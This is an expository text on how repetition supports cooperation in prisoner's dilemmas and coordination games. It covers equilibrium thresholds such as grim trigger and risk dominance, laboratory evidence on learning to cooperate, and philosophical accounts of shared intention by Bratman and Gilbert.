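To discover turn-taking, a learner must compare whole strategies rather than single choices. If "go wherever we did not meet last time" is among the strategies she compares, she may learn it by reinforcement, because two players who both follow it meet every time after their first success. But the number of possible strategies grows quickly. With two options, a plan that depends only on the previous round specifies a choice for the start and for each of the four possible outcomes, which allows 2⁵ = 32 plans. A complete plan for three rounds must cover 21 histories, which allows more than two million. Nobody can try them all, so people who take turns after a few rounds must start from a short list of rules that seem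 natural or fair. A program that learns strategies needs a similar list or much more practice.

Weber came across evidence that people learn rules of this kind. In one of his growing groups, the minimum fell by 1 when a newcomer joined, and the members came to treat this as the custom, with several lowering their numbers in advance in later rounds. In a related experiment, a participant acting as manager decided when a group should grow. The minimum in one group fell whenever it grew and rose by exactly 1 in every other round, and by the later rounds all twelve members were following this pattern. Someone who averaged past choices could not have kept up with them. These cases show that a dozen people can coordinate on a rule for change without talking, even one that costs them money each time somebody joins. Weber was not looking for these customs and saw them in only two groups, so it remains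 unclear how common such learning is.

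## How does repetition make cooperation possible in the prisoner's dilemma?

In a single prisoner's dilemma, a player earns more by defecting whatever her partner does (5 instead of 3 if he cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if he defects). Suppose two people who will play only twice both cooperate in the first round, perhaps because each misread the payoffs. This gives neither a reason to cooperate again, although similar luck at the doors could lead both players to repeat their choices. It can even strengthen the incentive to defect, because a player who concludes that her partner always cooperates expects to gain 2 by defecting, but only 1 if she expects him to defect.

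Cooperation can pay only if what she does now affects what her partner does later.

### Grim trigger

The simplest strategy with this effect is grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until either player defects, then defects forever. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, points out that the player keeps defecting even if she was the first to defect.

Suppose her partner uses grim trigger. If she cooperates in every round, she earns 3 each time, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. If she defects now, she earns 5, but he will defect in every later round. The best she can do then is to defect as well and earn 1 each time, so her total is 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

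3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. By defecting, she gains 2 today and loses 2 in every later round, and when δ is 1/2 the later rounds together count as much as today. Waiting to defect doesn't help her, because she faces the same comparison in every round until somebody defects.

If there is a five-in-six chance of another round, as in Duffy and Fehr's experiment, cooperating is worth 18 and defecting only 10. Her partner would also carry out the threat. Once either player has defected, each expects the other to defect forever, so defecting is the best reply. It is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium for both players to use grim trigger.

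### The folk theorem

Grim trigger can support many other patterns too. Suppose one player cooperates in every round while the other repeats a cycle of cooperating twice and then defecting once, and any departure from this pattern makes both defect forever. The first player averages 2 per round and the second about 3.67. When δ is 5/6, this is an equilibrium, because the first player would lose more by defecting than by accepting the other's periodic defections.

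The general result is called the folk theorem because its origins are unclear. With two players, any pair of average payoffs they can produce together is possible in equilibrium if δ is close enough to 1 and each player gets more than she can guarantee herself. In this dilemma, a player can guarantee herself 1 per round by always defecting, so the players can sustain any pair of average payoffs they can produce together that gives each of them more than 1.

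Always defecting is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are, so the theorem explains how cooperation is possible without predicting that it will happen. Rasmusen concludes that claiming a particular behaviour arises in equilibrium in such a game is meaningless, because almost any behaviour does. The economist Jean Tirole called the number of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches" (quoted in Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*).

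The players may also want different equilibria, as in the battle of the sexes. She prefers the lopsided pattern to equal cooperation, and he prefers the same pattern with the roles reversed. The forum post *Most Prisoner’s Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* argues that players with different favourites may not reach any equilibrium, partly because each may accept losses now to influence what the other does later.

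### From a dilemma to a stag hunt

Even if the players consider only equal cooperation and constant defection, they have a coordination problem. Suppose each must choose between grim trigger and always defecting, and δ is 0.75. Their total payoffs are:

| Repeated dilemma, δ = 0.75 | Grim trigger | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 12, 12 | 3, 8 |
| Always defect | 8, 3 | 4, 4 |

A player who expects the other to use grim trigger does better by using it too, which earns 12 instead of the 8 from constant defection. If the player expects constant defection, defecting earns 4 and grim trigger earns only 3. The four payoffs are in the same order as those in the stag hunt, with grim trigger in place of the stag and constant defection in place of the hare.

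Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, traces the idea to the philosophers Thomas Hobbes and David Hume. Hobbes answered a "Foole" who thought it reasonable to break agreements by warning that nobody would knowingly accept such a person into society. Hume wrote that he would do a service even for someone he felt no kindness toward, because he foresaw that the other would return it. Both arguments rely on later dealings, which Skyrms represents with a table like the one above. He argues that repetition turns the problem of cooperation into the problem of the stag hunt without solving it, since a Foole who expects to meet other Fooles is still right to defect.

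Learning about a partner's strategy can help a player in the repeated game, but not in a single round. If she learns that he uses grim trigger, she has a reason to cooperate, provided δ is above one half. Repetition can therefore give her an incentive to cooperate, but she may still not know which strategy he uses.

### How confident must a player be?

Compared with always defecting, grim trigger costs her 1 if her partner turns out to be a defector, because she cooperates alone in the first round and defects from then on. If he uses grim trigger too, it gains her

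G = 3/(1 − δ) − 5 − δ/(1 − δ) = (4δ − 2)/(1 − δ).

Let p be the probability she gives to his using grim trigger. She should use it herself if pG ≥ 1 − p, or

p ≥ 1/(1 + G) = (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1).

| Weight of the next round (δ) | Gain if he uses grim trigger | Loss if he always defects | Confidence she needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | Certainty |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 1 | 1/5 |
| 5/6 | 8 | 1 | 1/9 |
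| 0.9 | 16 | 1 | 1/17 |

At δ = 0.5, cooperation is an equilibrium, but defecting is better for a player who has any doubt that her partner is a cooperator. At δ = 0.75, she should cooperate even if she thinks he is four times as likely to be a defector as a cooperator.

The threshold at 0.6 is where grim trigger becomes risk-dominant over always defecting. Above it, grim trigger is the better bet for a player who thinks her partner is equally likely to use either strategy. Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived this stricter threshold from a set of axioms. Let T be the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, R the payoff for joint cooperation, P the payoff for joint defection and S the payoff for cooperating alone. The two thresholds are

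- (T − R)/(T − P) for cooperation to be an equilibrium, which is 2/4 here;
- (T − R + P − S)/(T − S) for it to be risk-dominant, which is 3/5 here.

Only the second threshold, the one for risk dominance, depends on S, the lone cooperator's payoff, often called the sucker's payoff. If a lone cooperator lost 5 instead of earning nothing, cooperation would still be an equilibrium from δ = 0.5, but it would be risk-dominant only from δ = 0.8. In *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, Breitmoser (2013) describes considering this payoff as the approach's novel idea. One axiom he lists is that cooperation should disappear as the sucker's payoff falls without limit. Another gives equal weight to the gain from defecting on a cooperator, T − R, and the loss from cooperating with a defector, P − S. Laboratory results follow the second threshold more closely than the first.

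The difference between the thresholds matters to economists who study whether firms can keep prices high without an explicit agreement. Spagnolo and Blonski (2001) had already pointed out that defection risk-dominates cooperation in many games where cooperation is an equilibrium, including some in which two competing firms restrict their output.

Comparing just two strategies is a simplification. The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten defined risk dominance, which they introduced, only for finite games. Nobody had extended their full method to infinite games when Blonski and Spagnolo (2015), in *Prisoners’ other Dilemma*, proposed comparing a cooperative equilibrium directly with constant defection. They had good reason to use grim trigger to represent cooperation, because it earns as much as any other cooperative strategy against a partner who cooperates until someone defects.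 It earns more than the others against a constant defector, because it stops cooperating after one round. But a real partner might do something else, such as cooperate for a while and then defect, and a single number p cannot describe all these possibilities.

Breitmoser reaches the same threshold in another way. He considers strategies that cooperate with high probability after joint cooperation, with low probability after joint defection, and with some intermediate probability after only one player defects, whichever player it was. These strategies can form an equilibrium that is robust to small disturbances to the payoffs and lapses of memory only when δ is above the risk-dominance threshold. The threshold therefore doesn't depend entirely on the choice between grim trigger and always defecting.

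Players who can talk beforehand may start out more than 50 percent confident that the other will cooperate. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, suggests that talking reduces their uncertainty without removing it, and so proposes a threshold between the other two. With the payoffs used here, this threshold is about 0.51 for players who are 90 percent sure of each other. The sucker's payoff still matters to them because they have some doubt, whereas players who were certain of each other could ignore it.

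### A known last round

Grim trigger works only if there is always a chance of another round. If both players know they will play exactly ten rounds, they have no future cooperation to protect in the tenth, so both defect. In the ninth, both know that they will defect in the tenth whatever happens, so they gain nothing by cooperating. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the players defect from the start. They earn 10 each, when they could have earned 30 each by cooperating throughout. Reasoning from the last round back to the first in this way is called backward induction.

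Not knowing exactly when the game will end doesn't necessarily help players cooperate. Rasmusen distinguishes a game that will stop at some uncertain time before a fixed date from one that has the same chance of stopping after every round. In the first game, cooperation still unravels because the longest possible future shrinks as the date approaches. In the second, which Duffy and Fehr created with their die, players who reach round fifty have the same prospects of further play as they had in round one.

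In the two-door game, players can keep coordinating even when they know which round is last. If they have been meeting at Door 1, they still want to match in the tenth and final round, and returning there is still an equilibrium. Backward induction rules out cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with a known last round because the one-shot game has only one equilibrium, in which both players defect.

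People often cooperate in finite games, even though the equilibrium requires them to defect in every round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, even the sophisticated subjects in an early experiment by Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher did not always defect. They may have been kind or confused, but their cooperation can also be explained without assuming either.

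### A small doubt about the partner

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed that a small doubt about one player can restore cooperation between two self-interested people. Suppose one player thinks there is a small chance that her partner can play only tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. In fact, he can choose freely and cares only about his payoffs.

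As long as one player behaves like a tit-for-tat player, the other can't rule out that he is one, so she gains by cooperating. If he ever defects without provocation, he reveals that he isn't one. Backward induction then applies, and both defect until the end. A player who isn't a tit-for-tat player therefore imitates one. Near the end, his reputation is worth less than the gain from one defection, and cooperation breaks down.

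Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on the payoffs and the size of the doubt, but not on the length of the game. With the payoffs used here and a doubt of 10 percent, the player whose strategy is in doubt is certain to imitate tit-for-tat while more than 62 rounds remain. If we exclude equilibria that are worse for both players than another equilibrium, both cooperate in at least the first 937 rounds of a 1,000-round game, or at least the first 397 if the doubt is 1 percent. These limits are loose, so cooperation may last much longer, but they don't guarantee any cooperation in a game of fifty rounds.

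The players can cooperate even when only he is in doubt. Suppose she knows that he is an ordinary self-interested player, but he isn't sure that she knows. He keeps imitating tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving her, and she pretends to be deceived because she profits too. The players still cooperate until near the end with further layers of uncertainty, such as when he knows that she knows but she isn't sure that he does. Backward induction fails as long as it is not common knowledge that he is self-interested.

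The kind of doubt the players have also matters. In a second version, each thinks there is a small chance that the other would rather cooperate with a cooperator than defect against one. Cooperation until near the end is again an equilibrium, but now both players must have this doubt, and constant defection is also an equilibrium. Two players who actually had such preferences would be playing a stag hunt in every round, so each would still need to expect the other to cooperate. Suspecting that a partner follows tit-for-tat does more to support cooperation, because a tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then returns cooperation regardless of what he expects the other to do.

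Doubt about the length of the game can have a similar effect. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible. This departure also brings back the many possible outcomes of the folk theorem, so the players again have to settle on one.

### Tit-for-tat and forgiveness

If two players use grim trigger and one defects by mistake, they never cooperate again. Tit-for-tat punishes a defection only once, but two players who both use it don't recover from a mistake either. If the first player defects by accident, the second copies that defection in the next round, while the first copies the second's earlier cooperation. They then take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 per round instead of 3.

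She could end this by ignoring his mistake. At δ = 0.75, forgiving him is worth 12 to her, and retaliating is worth about 11.4. With these payoffs, any player patient enough to be strictly better off cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner is also patient enough to prefer forgiving that partner's first defection. She would therefore not want to carry out her threat to retaliate, which is why, as Rasmusen notes, tit-for-tat is not subgame-perfect, unlike grim trigger.

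Players can avoid both problems if they both defect for two rounds after any unscheduled defection, then cooperate again. During the punishment, each expects the other to defect and so has no reason to cooperate. However, the shorter the punishment, the more patient players must be for it to deter them.

| Strategy used by both players | What follows one mistaken defection | Lowest δ at which it deters defection |
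|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | Both defect for ever | 0.50 |
| Two-round punishment | Both defect for two rounds, then cooperate | 0.62 |
| Tit-for-tat | They take turns defecting on each other | 0.67 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | Both defect for one round, then cooperate | None below 1 |

Win-stay-lose-shift cooperates if both players made the same choice in the last round and defects otherwise. It restores cooperation fastest after a mistake, but with these payoffs it returns to cooperation too soon to deter defection. A player who defects against it gains 2 immediately and loses 2 one round later, so anyone who discounts the future at all does better by defecting.

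When mistakes are possible, a strategy may need some forgiveness to last. In *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, Dal Bó and Pujals (2020) study patient players who occasionally make mistakes, where strategies that earn more become more common. They identify a large class of strategies that, once common enough, persist against any finite set of rivals. None is unforgiving, and those that treat both players alike cooperate.

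The political scientist Robert Axelrod did much to make tit-for-tat famous by running tournaments in which computer programs played the repeated dilemma against one another. Tit-for-tat won on total score, though it can never outscore its partner in a match. It never defects first, and it can take advantage of a cooperating partner only after that partner has taken advantage of it, so at best it ties. It won because it scored well with many different partners, especially those who kept cooperating.

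A tournament's result depends on which strategies enter. Breitmoser cites later work in which win-stay-lose-shift does better than tit-for-tat when most players are cooperative, because it can restore cooperation after one player defects. This advantage matters less among exploitative players, since win-stay-lose-shift cooperates every other round against a constant defector.

Cooperation also did well when Axelrod simulated evolution among strategies. *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Nachbar, 1989) attributes this to the strategies Axelrod allowed. Every equilibrium of the full finite game leads to defection, but with Axelrod's restricted set, cooperation was an equilibrium and pure defection was not. Nachbar ran new simulations that kept the equilibria of the finite game. Defectors eventually exploited the cooperators and drove them out, although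 partial cooperation could flourish for a long time first.

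## Do people learn to cooperate in repeated prisoner's dilemmas?

In a simulation like Nachbar's, a strategy can only become more or less common, but people can change their strategies. In a laboratory, they can learn in two ways. Within one repeated game, a player learns about a single partner, who is also learning about her. When that game ends, the experimenter usually pairs her with somebody else for the next. She can no longer reward or punish her old partner, but she has a better idea of what people in the room tend to do and which choices earn more.

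The earliest experiments gave participants little chance to learn from one repeated game to the next, because they played only one under each set of conditions. In 1978 Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced the method of ending a game at random with a probability known to the players. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, 19 percent of participants cooperated in the first round when the chance of another round was 10.5 percent, and 36 percent did when it was 89.5 percent. In a second experiment, in 1983, the rate rose from 18 to 37 percent as the chance of another round increased to one half, then fell to 29 percent when it was 89.5 percent. Participants played against an experimenter who followed a fixed strategy that they weren't told. Roth later called the results "equivocal".

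### Games with and without a last round

Repetition could raise cooperation because people expect to meet again, or just because they play more rounds together. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, separated these explanations in an experiment with 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Some played dilemmas in which a die roll after each round gave a three-in-four chance of another, so games averaged four rounds. Others played exactly four rounds. No two students met in more than one game, and the order of pairings ensured that a student's choices could not affect how later partners treated her.

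The table shows how many cooperated in each round, from the fourth game onwards.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-in-four chance of another round | 46% | 41% | 39% | 35% |
| Exactly four rounds | 35% | 22% | 19% | 11% |

Some people played games of exactly four rounds, and others played games with no known last round. At the start of a game, both groups could expect three more rounds on average, but more people cooperated when there was no known last round, so the number of rounds can't explain the whole effect of repetition. In the last round of the four-round games, people cooperated about as rarely as others did in dilemmas played only once, where the rate was 9 or 10 percent.

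Cooperation also changed differently in the two groups as people played more games. Between the first game and the tenth, cooperation over all rounds fell from 32 to 21 percent in the four-round games and from 20 to 7 percent in the two-round games. With a three-in-four chance of another round, it varied between 28 and 54 percent, with no downward trend.

The decline in the fixed games is consistent with people gradually discovering backward induction. Engle-Warnick (2007), in *Five Indefinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, credits Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker with showing in 1986 that people learn this reasoning as they play finite games. A player who has seen partners defect in the last round has a reason to defect one round earlier next time, so experience can move the first defection towards the start of the game. Dal Bó's students had not completed this process after nine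 games, since they still cooperated in a fifth of their choices in the tenth.

Dal Bó also tested the threshold at which cooperation becomes an equilibrium, using two dilemmas with slightly different payoffs. Cooperation can be an equilibrium only if δ is at least 0.54 in the first and 0.45 in the second, so when δ is one half, it is an equilibrium only in the second. At that value, both players cooperated in 3 percent of rounds in the first dilemma and 19 percent in the second. The risk-dominance threshold doesn't explain this difference, because it is two-thirds in both games.

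Even in the second dilemma, grim trigger was risky. With Dal Bó's payoffs, a player choosing between grim trigger and constant defection should cooperate only if she is at least 87.5 percent sure that her partner will also use grim trigger, so it isn't surprising that most people did not manage to cooperate there.

### Learning over dozens of games

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, gave people much more practice. In about 50 minutes, each of 266 New York University students played between 23 and 77 repeated dilemmas, with a new random partner for each game. A player who defected on a cooperator earned 50 points, a lone cooperator earned 12, and two defectors earned 25 each. The experimenters created six versions of the game by varying the payoff for joint cooperation and the chance of another round.

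The table lists the versions by how confident a player must be that her partner will use grim trigger, if the only other strategy is always defecting. The last two columns show how many players cooperated in the first round of a game.

| Payoff for joint cooperation | Chance of another round | Confidence needed | Cooperation in the first game | Cooperation over all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1/2 | No confidence is enough | 34% | 10% |
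| 32 | 3/4 | 81% | 34% | 26% |
| 40 | 1/2 | 72% | 54% | 19% |
| 48 | 1/2 | 38% | 57% | 39% |
| 40 | 3/4 | 27% | 37% | 61% |
| 48 | 3/4 | 16% | 57% | 85% |

In their first game, people hardly responded to the chance of another round. When joint cooperation paid 40, they even cooperated less often in the longer games than in the shorter ones. Across all the games they played, however, they cooperated more often in the longer games at every payoff.

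People learned to defect in the version in the first row, where cooperation can't be an equilibrium. In games that began within the first ten rounds of a session, 29 percent cooperated at the start, but after 110 rounds of play only 6 percent did. In the two versions where cooperation is an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, the rate fell from 31 to 22 percent. In the three versions where it is also risk-dominant, the rate rose from 47 to 71 percent.

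These averages hide large differences between sessions. Cooperation rose from the first game to the last in six of the nine sessions where it was risk-dominant, and fell in the other three. Where it was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, it rose in only one of six sessions. Only the most favourable version, in the last row, led to high cooperation in all three of its sessions. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that cooperation must be an equilibrium to persist as players gain experience, but that neither this nor risk dominance is enough to make it increase.

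Comparing the third and fifth rows suggests how this learning works. In the third, 54 percent of people cooperated at the start of their first game, but cooperating was worthwhile only if at least 72 percent of partners would sustain it. People who cooperated usually did worse as a result, and cooperation became rare. In the fifth, only 37 percent began by cooperating, but 27 percent was enough, so cooperators did better than defectors and others had a reason to cooperate too. The fourth row fits this pattern less well, because 57 percent cooperated at first, well above the required 38 percent, yet the average over all games was only 39 percent. First-round choices may overstate how many partners will sustain cooperation, since not everybody who cooperates in the first round is using grim trigger.

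In their later survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 participants. They then used a statistical model to estimate how people with different amounts of experience would have played under the payoffs from Roth and Murnighan's first experiment.

| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
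| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

A high chance of another round adds 13 percentage points to cooperation in the first game and 61 in the fifteenth. With these payoffs, cooperation becomes risk-dominant when the chance of another round, δ, is exactly one half, and at that value the estimates barely change with experience. The figures for the fifteenth game are less certain because fewer experiments lasted that long. But if they are roughly right, Roth and Murnighan found a weak effect largely because their participants had little practice.

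Playing many repeated games makes people more sensitive to their incentives, so they cooperate less when they expect each game to be short and more when they expect it to be long and joint cooperation pays well.

### What people take from one game to the next

In all six versions of the 2011 experiment, people whose last partner had begun by cooperating were more likely to begin the next game by cooperating. The difference was 34 percentage points when joint cooperation paid 40 and the chance of another round was three in four, and between 7 and 15 points in the other versions. The new partner was usually a different person, so players seem to have treated the last partner's choice as evidence of how the whole group would play. People in Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's experiments similarly used the last result to predict what a group would do.

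In most versions, people were also more likely to cooperate after a long game than after a short one. The length of one game didn't help them predict the length of the next, because after every round the computer used the same announced probability to decide whether the game continued. But people whose games happened to last longer may have a more vivid sense of what they could lose by defecting. Two groups with identical incentives could therefore reach different levels of cooperation by chance.

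Dal Bó and Fréchette also estimated which of six strategies experienced players were using. Two of them, constant defection and tit-for-tat, could account for 80 percent of the data from games that began after 110 rounds. Strategies are hard to tell apart this way, because two tit-for-tat players who cooperate throughout a game make the same choices as two players using grim trigger, or two who would cooperate whatever happened. Still, the estimate suggests that most experienced cooperators were ready to respond to a defection.

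Responding to a defection matters only if the defector is still the player's partner. Dal Bó cites an experiment by John Duffy and Jack Ochs in which each round had a 90 percent chance of being followed by another. People cooperated 55 percent of the time when they kept the same partner throughout a game, and 6 percent when they changed partners after every round. Cooperation grew with experience only among those who kept their partners. Both groups repeated the same stage game, so repetition alone could not have produced the difference.

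Engle-Warnick varied the stage game but used the same randomly drawn game lengths for each type. His participants played 20 repeated games, with a four-in-five chance of another round after each round. In one type, a prisoner's dilemma, both players earned 90 Canadian cents if they cooperated and 60 if they defected, while a lone defector earned 180 and a lone cooperator nothing. About half the players defected at the start of their first game, and defection became more common over the 20 games. In another type, a stag hunt, a safe choice always earned 90 cents, and a risky one earned 120 if both players took it and nothing otherwise. There, the risky choice became more common over the 20 games.

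The same threshold calculation helps explain why. In the dilemma, a player needed to be two-thirds sure that her partner would use grim trigger. In the stag hunt, a player could make the risky choice once and give it up if her partner did not join her. To try this, she needed to be only three-eighths sure that he would make the risky choice from the start and stick with it, because she lost 90 cents once if he did not and gained 30 cents in every round if he did.

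The stag hunt also shows why the two kinds of learning should be kept separate. The risky choice became more common from one game to the next but tended to become less common within each game. Someone who looked only at the rounds of a single game might have concluded that people were learning to play safe.

### A partner who always plays grim trigger

When two people fail to cooperate, it is hard to tell whether they misunderstood their incentives or doubted each other. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed the doubt by replacing one player with a computer. They told 100 students at the University of California, Irvine, that the computer would always use grim trigger, and tested whether the students understood the strategy. Before each choice, the screen showed what the computer would do in that round.

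With the computer as her partner, a player only had to weigh an immediate gain against later losses. If both cooperated, she earned 75 points per round. If she defected, she earned 120 once and then at most 30 in each later round. Cooperation therefore earned more on average if δ was above one half. She didn't have to guess which of many equilibria a human partner had in mind, and she was unlikely to cooperate out of kindness to a computer.

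Each student played 24 games, four at each of six values of δ. In the first round, 9.5 percent cooperated when δ was 0.1 and 76 percent when it was 0.7. This effect is much stronger than the one Duffy and colleagues estimate for experiments in which people play each other. Because the computer behaved the same way at every value of δ, the result is good evidence that a longer future makes people cooperate by changing their incentives.

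The comparison with human partners also suggests that much of people's failure to cooperate comes from doubt about the other player. The comparison is inexact, because the students met six different values of δ in one session, which may have drawn their attention to δ, while participants in the experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled had played under only one value up to that point.

People made many mistakes even when they had no doubt about their partner. They should have cooperated in the first round of a third of the games, but they did so in 48 percent. Some of these mistakes lost them few points. When δ was 0.4, a player who always cooperated could expect 125 points, compared with 140 for one who always defected. When δ was 0.1, the gap was larger, 83 points compared with 123, and far fewer people cooperated.

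Students also made errors when the better choice was clear. At least once, 52 percent of them cooperated after defecting earlier in the same game, when the computer was certain to defect for the rest of it. A few may have been testing whether the computer would do as promised, but 24 percent did this in at least three games.

Many students also began by cooperating and defected later. Duffy and colleagues suspect that some of them were trying to guess the last round, so they could take the extra points before the computer could punish them. Guessing can't help on average, because the chance of another round never changes. Students who did well on a test of cognitive reflection earned more and were less likely to cooperate after defecting, but they were more likely to try to guess the last round. Only two of the 100 students made the best choice every time.

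In experiments with human partners, a player who defects after several rounds of joint cooperation has not necessarily lost trust in her partner, because some people mistakenly defect in the same way against a computer that they know will never defect first.

### Letting one player choose second

Researchers can reduce a player's doubt about a human partner by having the two move one after the other. In *Empirical Evidence on Repeated Sequential Games*, Ghidoni and Suetens (2019) did this with some pairs, using the payoffs and continuation probabilities from Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment. In each round, the second player saw the first player's choice before making her own, so she could cooperate without any risk of being the only one to do so.

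Having one player move after the other in each round doesn't change the δ at which cooperation becomes an equilibrium. But suppose joint cooperation earns each player 40 points and there is a one-in-two chance of another round. If both players choose at the same time, each must be at least 72 percent sure that the other will use grim trigger for cooperating to be worthwhile. A second mover who has just seen her partner cooperate knows that he doesn't always defect. If she believes he is playing grim trigger, she expects 80 points from cooperating and 75 from defecting, so she cooperates. If he can work this out, he has a reason to cooperate first.

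Among experienced players, moving in sequence rather than at the same time raised cooperation by about 40 percentage points in the games with intermediate incentives to cooperate. In these games, many pairs who moved at the same time had enough reason to cooperate but too little confidence in each other. Moving in sequence made little difference where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, because players had good reason to defect even without doubts about each other. It also made little difference where the incentives were strongest, because most people cooperated anyway.

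### Who tries to cooperate?

People with identical incentives and similar experience still behave differently. About a fifth of the students in Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment made the same first-round choice in every game they played. In 2025, Dal Bó and Fréchette reported a link between choosing stag in a simple stag hunt and cooperating in repeated dilemmas. This is useful because researchers had previously found few personal characteristics that reliably distinguish people who try to cooperate from those who don't.

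The correlation between choosing stag and cooperating suggests that adding more rounds won't affect everybody equally, because people may differ in their confidence in a partner or their willingness to act when unsure. The correlation doesn't show which of these differences matters. Pairing people with a computer could help separate both from other explanations. If people who choose stag were no more cooperative than others towards a computer they knew was using grim trigger, their greater cooperation with human partners would probably come from how they deal with uncertainty.

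### Do people carry cooperation into other games?

If repetition creates a habit of cooperating, people might keep the habit after the incentive is gone. Duffy and Fehr describe a 2013 experiment in which Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand tested this. Participants first played repeated dilemmas with payoffs that encouraged either cooperation or defection. They then played several one-shot games with anonymous partners, including one where they could contribute to a common fund and another where they could give money away. Those who had experienced widespread cooperation behaved more generously than those who had experienced defection.

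Future rewards can't explain this, because the later games were played only once. Repetition seems to have changed what people were inclined to do, or what they thought others would do. So people may cooperate in a one-shot game partly because of habits they formed in repeated dealings elsewhere.

Success in a coordination game can also increase cooperation in a later dilemma. In an experiment by Marc Knez and Colin Camerer, which Duffy and Fehr also describe, groups that had coordinated well in a seven-choice minimum-effort game went on to cooperate more in a seven-choice dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, even though self-interested players should have defected.

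Duffy and Fehr found much less carry-over. They switched 14 groups of ten between the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, and later back again. Groups often learned to cooperate in the stag hunt, but full cooperation there never survived the switch to the dilemma. A habit of defecting in the dilemma usually, though not always, disappeared in the stag hunt.

The change could be as small as raising a lone defector's pay from 15 to 25 cents when joint cooperation paid 20. A player who expected her partner to cooperate would then gain 5 cents by defecting, instead of losing 5. Even when partners change after every round, a group can in principle sustain cooperation if anyone who meets a defector then defects on everyone else, because defection spreads through the group and eventually hurts the first defector. But all ten members must expect one defection to have this effect, which is much more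 than they need to expect to cooperate in a stag hunt.

Before each new repeated game, Duffy and Fehr also asked most participants how many of the other nine would begin by cooperating. When the payoffs changed, these forecasts changed along with the players' choices. Participants remembered how the group had behaved in the earlier game, but they didn't expect the same behavior under the new incentives.

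## When is repeated cooperation intended and not just habit?

Under the working definition, cooperation is intended if each player does her part because of what she expects the other to do. This excludes habit, but it includes some behaviour that nobody would call cooperation. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, discuss Hawk-Dove, a game in which two people want the same resource. A dove offers to share it but backs down if the other tries to take it all. A hawk demands all of it and is ready to fight.

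| Hawk-Dove | Dove | Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Dove | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Hawk | 3, 0 | −5, −5 |

Suppose both players know that people in her position almost always play hawk and people in his almost always play dove. She plays hawk because she expects him to back down, and he backs down because he expects her to fight. Each would switch if they expected the other to switch, so they meet the definition, although she is simply taking the resource from him.

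Two people who defect forever in a repeated dilemma can also meet this condition. When δ is 0.75, for example, each does best to defect if she expects her partner to always defect, but would do better to cooperate if she expected her partner to use grim trigger.

One more condition excludes both cases. Given her own action, each player must also prefer that the other does his part. The dove in Hawk-Dove fails this condition because he would get 2 instead of 0 if the hawk played dove. Constant defectors also fail it, because each would earn more if the other cooperated. Two people who meet at the same door satisfy it, as do two people who cooperate in a repeated dilemma.

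Many philosophers would still not say that such players are acting together. Two people can want each other to succeed and respond to each other while each pursues a purely private goal. Three accounts of what is missing have been especially influential.

### Three accounts of acting together

In *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, Bratman (2008) imagines two friends walking together down Fifth Avenue while a stranger walks alongside them. All three keep roughly the same pace and avoid bumping into each other. Each takes account of what the others are doing, and they all know this. But only the friends are walking together in the sense that interests Bratman, because only they share an intention to do so.

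He builds this shared intention out of the ordinary intentions of two people. It exists if:

- Each intends that the two of them walk together, and not only that she herself walks.
- Each intends this to happen partly because the other intends it too. Two gangsters who each plan to drag the other along fail this condition.
- Each intends their more detailed plans to fit together. Someone who wants to go to New York with a friend, but plans to trick him into taking the train when he means to drive, fails this one.
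- Each is at least slightly disposed to help the other if he needs it.
- Each one's intention lasts only while she knows that the other still has his.
- Each responds to the other's plans and actions in ways that help them to walk together.
- All of this is common knowledge between them.

Bratman calls the second condition interlocking intentions and the sixth mutual responsiveness. In 1992 he had used similar conditions to define "shared cooperative activity". He proposes that the seven conditions together are enough for a shared intention, but allows that people might share one in other ways.

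Gilbert (1990) argues in *Walking Together* that conditions like these leave out what the walkers owe each other. Suppose Jack and Sue are out for a walk together and Jack absent-mindedly draws ahead. Sue may call to him to slow down, and both understand that she is entitled to complain. Now suppose instead that they merely happen to be walking side by side, each wants this to continue, and each knows that the other wants it. If Jack draws ahead, Sue may be disappointed, but she is not entitled to rebuke him. Even telling each other their goals would not entitle her to do so.

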